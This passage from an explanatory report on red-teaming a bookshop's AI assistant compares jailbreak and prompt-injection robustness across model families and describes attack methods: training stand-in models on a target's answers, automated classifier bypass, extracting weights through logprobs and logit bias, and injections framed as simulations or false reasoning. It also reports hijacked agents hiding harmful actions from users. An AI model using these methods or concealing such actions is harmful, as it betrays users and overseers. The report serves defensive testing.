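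An attacker can also make a stand-in more similar to the target by training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this for three pairs of models from different families, using answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the stand-in's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, both existing jailbreaks and new ones prepared on the retrained stand-in transferred better after the training. Training on another model's output therefore makes transfer more likely, at least between open-weight models. This training may also help explain the 2023 results, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

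MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* lists this kind of replication as one way to obtain a stand-in model. A filter for harmful content wouldn't stop it, because none of the 52,000 instructions is harmful. A provider that looks for bulk copying might stop it, but nobody in the experiment had to get past one.

**Stronger and weaker stand-ins.** Prompt injections transfer much better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running 13 models. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful injections on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others. Those that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus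 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contestants could reuse a successful injection on other models, which probably inflated some of these figures.

Two smaller studies found the same pattern. In *It's a TRAP!* (2025), injections that had worked on GPT-5 transferred 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested hidden instructions meant to make AI reviewers praise a scientific paper. Instructions tuned on GPT-5 raised the score from a DeepSeek reviewer by 2.72 points, while those tuned on DeepSeek raised the score from a GPT-5 reviewer by only 0.15.

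This is probably because an injection has to be strong to beat a robust model, which fits Angell's result. But an attack that is stronger on the stand-in doesn't always transfer better. *JailBound* used two versions of its search, and the one that did better on Qwen, the stand-in, transferred worse to every other model.

The bookshop's attacker can practise unobserved on a downloaded model, but attacks that beat a weak model often fail on a strong one. A robust proprietary model is better for practice, but its provider can see everything the attacker sends.

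### Whether it helps to name the version

Pasquini and colleagues argue that identifying a proprietary model still helps an attacker, because running the search on the provider's own API avoids any rate limit on the bookshop's chat box and gives the bookshop much less to notice.

The argument holds for the bookshop, but OpenAI can then see the search. He and colleagues measured an attack's effort in calls to the target because providers limit calls, and because repeated attacks can lead to warnings, restrictions or a suspended account. Rate limits hardly matter for a search of 20 calls per request, but 20 messages might not attract attention in the bookshop's chat box either, so the attacker gains little by searching elsewhere. Searching elsewhere helps most when it takes hundreds or thousands of calls, but a provider is also most likely to detect searches of that size.

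The bookshop can allow tests of its own application, but it can't waive OpenAI's usage terms for an account that the tester opens. An honest tester should check those terms, and ask the provider if necessary, before sending harmful requests in bulk.

The bare model also behaves differently from the application. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending agents, tested this by replaying injections that people had written against other models. The test scenario included two instructions not to obey commands in the material the model read. Removing both raised the injections' success rate on an open-weight model from 7.0 to 25.4 percent, while keeping either one held the rate near 7 percent. A tester who tried these injections only on the bare model would have overestimated their success rate against the application more than threefold.

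After the change of model, injections that imitated the format of a conversation or a tool call succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time, while those that disguised their text to avoid detectors succeeded about 0.4 percent. A tester can make a rehearsal more realistic by asking the bookshop for its real system prompt and tools.

### The provider's safeguards

A provider trains its model to refuse harmful requests and can add input and output classifiers, which work like an operator's guard models. It can also ban accounts and update the model for all its customers. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI protect Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with several such layers. The researchers built an open-source version and found that an ordinary language model, prompted with a few examples to act as a classifier, outperformed ShieldGemma, a specialised open-weight classifier.

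Classifiers can make a search far more expensive. According to UK AISI, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, and only one attack fully succeeded. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that later defeated them with 660,000 queries costing $330, and defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000 queries costing $210. In both cases, the attack triggered many flags and used accounts that the providers had exempted from bans. AISI concludes that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers said that some models' safeguards had improved a lot, though all remained vulnerable.

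The bookshop gets only part of this protection:

| Safeguard | What it does for the bookshop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Comes with the model | The system prompt and any fine-tuning, which can weaken it |
| Input and output classifiers | Block the kinds of harm the provider has chosen | The model, the service through which the bookshop reaches it, and sometimes settings the bookshop controls |
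| Account bans | Stop an attacker who practises on the provider's API | In the chat box, whether the bookshop can tell its customers apart |
| Central updates | Repair the model without work by the bookshop | Whether the bookshop has fixed its application to an older version |

Account bans work poorly against people using the chat box because all the bookshop's customers reach OpenAI through the bookshop's account. If one customer sends a thousand jailbreaks, OpenAI attributes them to the bookshop and may restrict the whole shop's access. The bookshop can reduce this risk by limiting how much each customer can send and by passing on an anonymous code for each one, if the provider accepts such codes.

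Classifiers also screen for misuse that concerns the provider rather than the bookshop. Both classifiers that Davies and colleagues attacked were meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons. If a customer talks the assistant into refunding a book they never bought, the conversation contains nothing that either classifier was built to detect. The bookshop needs its own limit on refunds, whichever model it uses.

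### Updates and exact versions

A provider can change a model at any time, and a weakness may disappear unannounced. How soon this happens depends partly on the model name the bookshop uses in its requests. OpenAI offers dated versions, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, as well as names ending in "latest". A dated version keeps its weaknesses for longer, but OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, more than 16 months after the date in its name.

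New versions can differ greatly from old ones in how often attacks succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 injections, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because some of the injections were chosen because they had worked on it, and none were chosen that way for the newer one. If a tester reports only "Gemini", readers can't tell which figure is relevant.

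The provider can also change its classifiers without renaming the model, so the tester should record the date of each test as well as the version. Davies and colleagues reported the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they used and the day in November 2025 to which their classifier results applied. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends keeping every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the version and settings of whatever judged the answers. It also recommends sending the original request without the jailbreak as many times as the attack, since a model that refuses once may answer on the fifth attempt anyway.

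These records help when the bookshop asks whether the provider has fixed a problem. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* and nothing has changed, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A jailbreak that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures are weak evidence of a fix. The chance of five straight failures is about 3 percent. If the jailbreak worked only one time in ten, the tester would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 percent. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful injections failed when repeated on the same model.

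### What an interface reveals besides text

Some APIs return each token's probability along with the token, usually as a logarithm called a logprob. Developers use logprobs to judge a model's confidence, and attackers can use them to measure progress. If a new wording lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 99 to 95 percent, the assistant still refuses, but the attacker knows the wording helped. Wu and colleagues describe such attacks as highly competitive with those that need gradients, though they may weaken when an API hides the probabilities. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* notes that these outputs can also appear in logs, where the operator never meant users to find them.

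In 2024, researchers showed that probabilities could even reveal some of a proprietary model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that they could not determine. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

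scores = *W* · state

Here *W* is the layer's table of weights, with *l* rows and *h* columns. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* basic patterns, and because *h* is much smaller than *l*, the scores can't vary freely. An attacker with enough lists can count the patterns to find *h*, then recover most of the information in *W*.

The width *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Finding it cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and recovering the whole layer cost $4 and $12, respectively. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the width for about $200 and estimated that recovering the layer would cost $2,000, but didn't do so. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed the widths.

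The method needed many queries, up to 20 million for ada's layer. It also needed logit bias, an API feature that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. Google and then OpenAI restricted the use of logit bias together with logprobs, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible, according to the researchers' summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and thought the method probably couldn't be extended to the rest of the model.

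Logprobs can still reveal smaller facts, such as the number format a model uses for its scores. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified this format with one API call. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. This might help an operator notice that a reseller of GPT-4 is serving something else, but it won't help anyone write a jailbreak.

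Fewer of OpenAI's models now return logprobs. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A post on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support logprobs. According to *message.output_text.logprobs is empty*, another developer could get logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off. Either way, the bookshop's customers see only the text unless its software passes the rest of the API's response to their browsers.

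### Fine-tuning through the provider

If the bookshop fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI, the weights stay private but the training examples come from the bookshop. Wu and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples considerably weakened a model's safeguards. The bookshop's staff are unlikely to add such examples deliberately, but if the shop trains on customer emails, anyone who writes to it can add a little to the training data. Training on harmless emails may also accidentally weaken the model's refusals, as it can with an open-weight model, and the fine-tuned model might repeat private details from the emails.

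When a company fine-tunes a proprietary model through the provider, the provider can check the uploaded examples and test the finished model. Nobody does this for a company that fine-tunes Llama on its own servers. However, the provider doesn't know which answers would be wrong for a bookshop, so the bookshop should give the tester access to the fine-tuned model through its account. Running the same requests on the standard model will then show which refusals the training has removed.

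## How do measured weaknesses differ between model families?

The bookshop's supplier could have fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama or rented the proprietary model GPT-5. Tests of named models partly support the assumption many buyers would make, that proprietary models are harder to attack, but they also find very large differences within each group.

### Chinese open-weight models and their American rivals

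The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

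The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to blame on details of method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of public weights, because CAISI's US models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The hijacking result is only a ratio, which could mean 12 percent against 1 or 96 against 8. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, but it could have done so only with gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models, because the other three are proprietary. The announcement was also political, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates".

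Those results are now history. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. The comparison models were DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on the Chinese side, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 on the American side. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives mixed results:

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
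|---|---|---|
| Known hijacking attacks | Chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, for four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | No attack succeeded |
| New hijacking attacks | Ran an automated search for attacks on each model, five times, for one task | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but less long than the US ones |
| Malicious hacking questions | Asked 30 questions, plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
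| Writing exploits as an agent | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked them plainly and with public jailbreaks | Answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but many more than the US ones |

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. On the hacking questions, the best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. The DeepSeek evaluation alone would have led a tester to expect almost the opposite.

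The result for known attacks is limited evidence that a model would resist new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time. The second row of the table is therefore a better guide to how GLM-5.2 would fare against a serious attacker, although it covers only one malicious task.

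### Differences among open-weight models

In November 2025, Cisco tested eight open-weight models with one of the AI security products it sells (Chang, Conley et al., 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*). It first sent each model 1,024 separate attack prompts, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue 96 harmful goals in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo used five strategies, such as opening with harmless questions and gradually escalating. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

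| Model | Developer | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.4 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.4 | 48.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7 | 87.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22.0 | 92.8 |

Attacks carried out through conversation succeeded 26 percent of the time against one of the eight models and 93 percent against another. Chang and colleagues point to the developers' priorities to explain the difference. Meta tells the companies that use Llama to tailor safety to their own products, and Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safety before release. Public weights can't explain the difference, since all eight models have them. The developer's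 nationality doesn't explain it either, since a Chinese model was third best at resisting the attacks and an American and a French model were the two worst.

That explanation is plausible for most of the table but doubtful for Gemma. The tested version has only one billion parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, so it may not follow a long conversation well enough to produce anything harmful. Gemma ranked only fifth on single prompts.

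The jump from single prompts to conversations, from 13.1 to 64.2 percent on average, also has more than one possible cause. Chang and colleagues attribute it to models' inability to keep up their defences over a long exchange. But a conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If an attack works 13.1 percent of the time and the attacker makes eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

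1 − (1 − 0.131)⁸ ≈ 67 percent

Extra chances could therefore explain a lot of the jump, but this doesn't prove that they explain all of it, because turns in a conversation aren't independent and the two tests used different requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both conducted the conversations and judged them. Cisco also has a commercial interest in alarming results, and writes in the paper that its findings should highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

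A newer test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten as single-message attacks using 11 known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent.

The increase came almost entirely from the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, where it averaged about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones was

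(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Their developers may have trained them to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, or the automated judges may have made mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that such judges often labelled safe answers as unsafe. They also call the finding about size preliminary because they tested so few models.

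### Open and proprietary models in one competition

Neither Cisco nor MLCommons tested a proprietary model. Dziemian and colleagues describe an agent-hijacking competition that included nine proprietary models and four open-weight ones: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. The organisers asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

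CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants found at least one successful attack on every model, and that more capable models were not consistently more robust. The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

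The most robust model and the most vulnerable one were both proprietary. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one attempt in 200 against one in 12. The open-weight Kimi K2 fell between them at 4.8 percent. The organisers' later replay of 2,679 successful injections shows the same mixture:

| Model | Weights | Replayed injections that worked |
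|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Proprietary | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

The replay is somewhat biased against the models that supplied many of the injections, such as Nova 1 Premier with 315, but the overall order was much the same as in the competition. Claude models were the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The open-weight models were generally weaker, as were Amazon's. A tester who knew only that a model was open-weight could therefore have guessed that it was fairly easy to hijack, but knowing only that a model was proprietary would have been much less useful.

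The size of the gap between models depends on what counts as a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and hid it from the user in about half of those. More robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried it out in 1 to 3 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.5 hid it in 24 percent of those cases. Gemini was roughly 5 to 16 times as vulnerable as these models if every harmful action counts, and 17 times as vulnerable as Opus if the model must also hide the action.

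Attack success also varied by the kind of agent. It was highest for agents that call tools (4.8 percent), followed by those that operate a computer through its screen (3.1 percent) and coding agents (2.5 percent). But Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2 percent of attacks succeeded. The bookshop's assistant only calls tools, so its tester should use Gemini's tool-calling figure of 8.9 percent.

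Some attacks worked on many models with only minor changes. In the most successful group, a single contestant wrote 63 near-identical attacks, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and presenting the malicious instructions as the simulation's controls. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers identified 27 strategies. Inserting false reasoning steps, as if the agent had already thought the matter through, had the highest success rate, at 4.3 percent, and emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6 percent. Success rates varied much less between strategies than between models, although most attempts combined several strategies, which blurs the differences between them.

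Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. The contestants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't go easier on Claude, but a neutral organiser would have been preferable. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing an injection.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish more recent results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI gives refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* quotes the card for GPT-5.6, and Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

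| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking | Refused 91.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injections typed in by the user, written by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Injections hidden in material an agent reads | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Injections against coding agents, adapted to the model | 0.41% succeeded; 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8 |

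In the last two rows, the two companies used different attackers and different tasks, so the results don't show that Claude is about nine times as hard to hijack as GPT-5.6 Sol. Equal rates can also measure different things. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, and contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same rate, but the first figure measures a model's willingness to help a hacker and the second measures how often strangers tricked an agent.

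Comparisons within one company are more informative. Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as its predecessor, and prompt injections succeeded against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a fifth as often as against Opus 4.8. Even these comparisons can be unreliable when a company changes its tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but it measured this partly on a new benchmark.

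An outside benchmark would solve part of the problem. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. The replayed injections are an outside measurement of Google's models, though Google has since replaced both Gemini versions the organisers tested.

### Causes that a comparison mixes

These generational improvements are about as large as many differences between companies, so comparing one company's old model with another's new one may mainly measure the models' age. Mistral Large 2, the worst performer in Cisco's tests, dates from July 2024, while gpt-oss-20b came out more than a year later.

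The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Claude models resisted hijacking better, with attacks succeeding 0.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5. Across all the models in the competition, however, scores on a difficult science exam were only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship could easily be due to chance (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training affects robustness more than capability does.

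Training a model to resist a particular attack doesn't guarantee that it will, though. Meta designed SecAlign 70B to resist prompt injection, but the contestants still supplied 217 different successful attacks on it for the replay. That was more than on Grok 4 or any GPT or Claude model, even though SecAlign appeared in fewer scenarios.

Two tests of the same model can give different results if only one includes the provider's filters. The competition excluded them. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left them on for the US models and added none to the Chinese ones, because a company that downloads a model gets no filters with it. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while vetted organisations can get the same model as Mythos 5.2 for work in those fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude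 Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same jailbreak test could therefore produce quite different scores for Fable and Mythos.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service or another company's, especially for security. A tester whose client rents GLM-5.2 from a host should repeat the important tests through that host.

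The method of judging also changes the results, sometimes drastically. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applies eight attacks to three open-weight models and scores the answers in three ways. Averaging its results over the attacks gives these success rates:

| How the study judged success | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains no standard refusal phrase | 45% | 74% | 87% |
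| A trained classifier rates it as harmful | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| A language model finds it specific and convincing | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Much of the disagreement comes from attacks that translate the request into a rare language. These succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by the first method and 2.7 percent by the third. The gap often arose because the model only translated the request back into English. All three methods ranked the models in the same order, but Vicuna looks about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 by the first two and nearly five times as vulnerable by the third. A ranking from one consistent test may therefore be more reliable than its percentages or ratios, which is a reason to treat CAISI's "12 times" as a rough figure.

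Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include at least one success, so some tasks must have nearly always worked and others nearly always failed. In the benchmarking study, Llama 2 received 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak, and gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, as judged by the strictest method.

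### What a family label tells a tester

A tester who knows that a model is open-weight has learned more about its deployment than about the model itself. Attackers can practice attacks on a copy, and there are no filters unless the operator or host has added them. In 2025, the label also gave testers a reasonable first guess about a model's vulnerability to hijacking, but GLM-5.2 shows that this guess is becoming less reliable. Proprietary models placed at both the top and the bottom of the competition's results, so a tester can infer very little from that label alone.

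Knowing both the developer and the version is much more useful than knowing the developer alone. Attacks on the three Claude 4.5 models all had success rates between 0.5 and 1.3 percent, so somebody who knew only the developer and the generation could have estimated the rate well. The developer's name alone would have been misleading for Gemini, which improved a lot between versions.

Family labels are least reliable for derivatives. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, but it and Llama 2 are at opposite ends of the table above. If a test shows that PaigeTurner descends from Llama 3.1, the tester can look up Llama's known weaknesses, but attacks may succeed at different rates against PaigeTurner.

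A good prior estimate also helps the tester decide how long to keep trying. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the tester would need about 34 attempts against a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the competition, and about 600 against one as robust as Claude Opus 4.5. These numbers are rough, because real attempts aren't independent and the bookshop's tester may be more or less skilled than the contestants. Still, 50 failed injections would be fairly good evidence that the assistant is more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, though not that it is more robust than Opus 4.5, since an assistant as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 would resist all 50 more than three times out of four.
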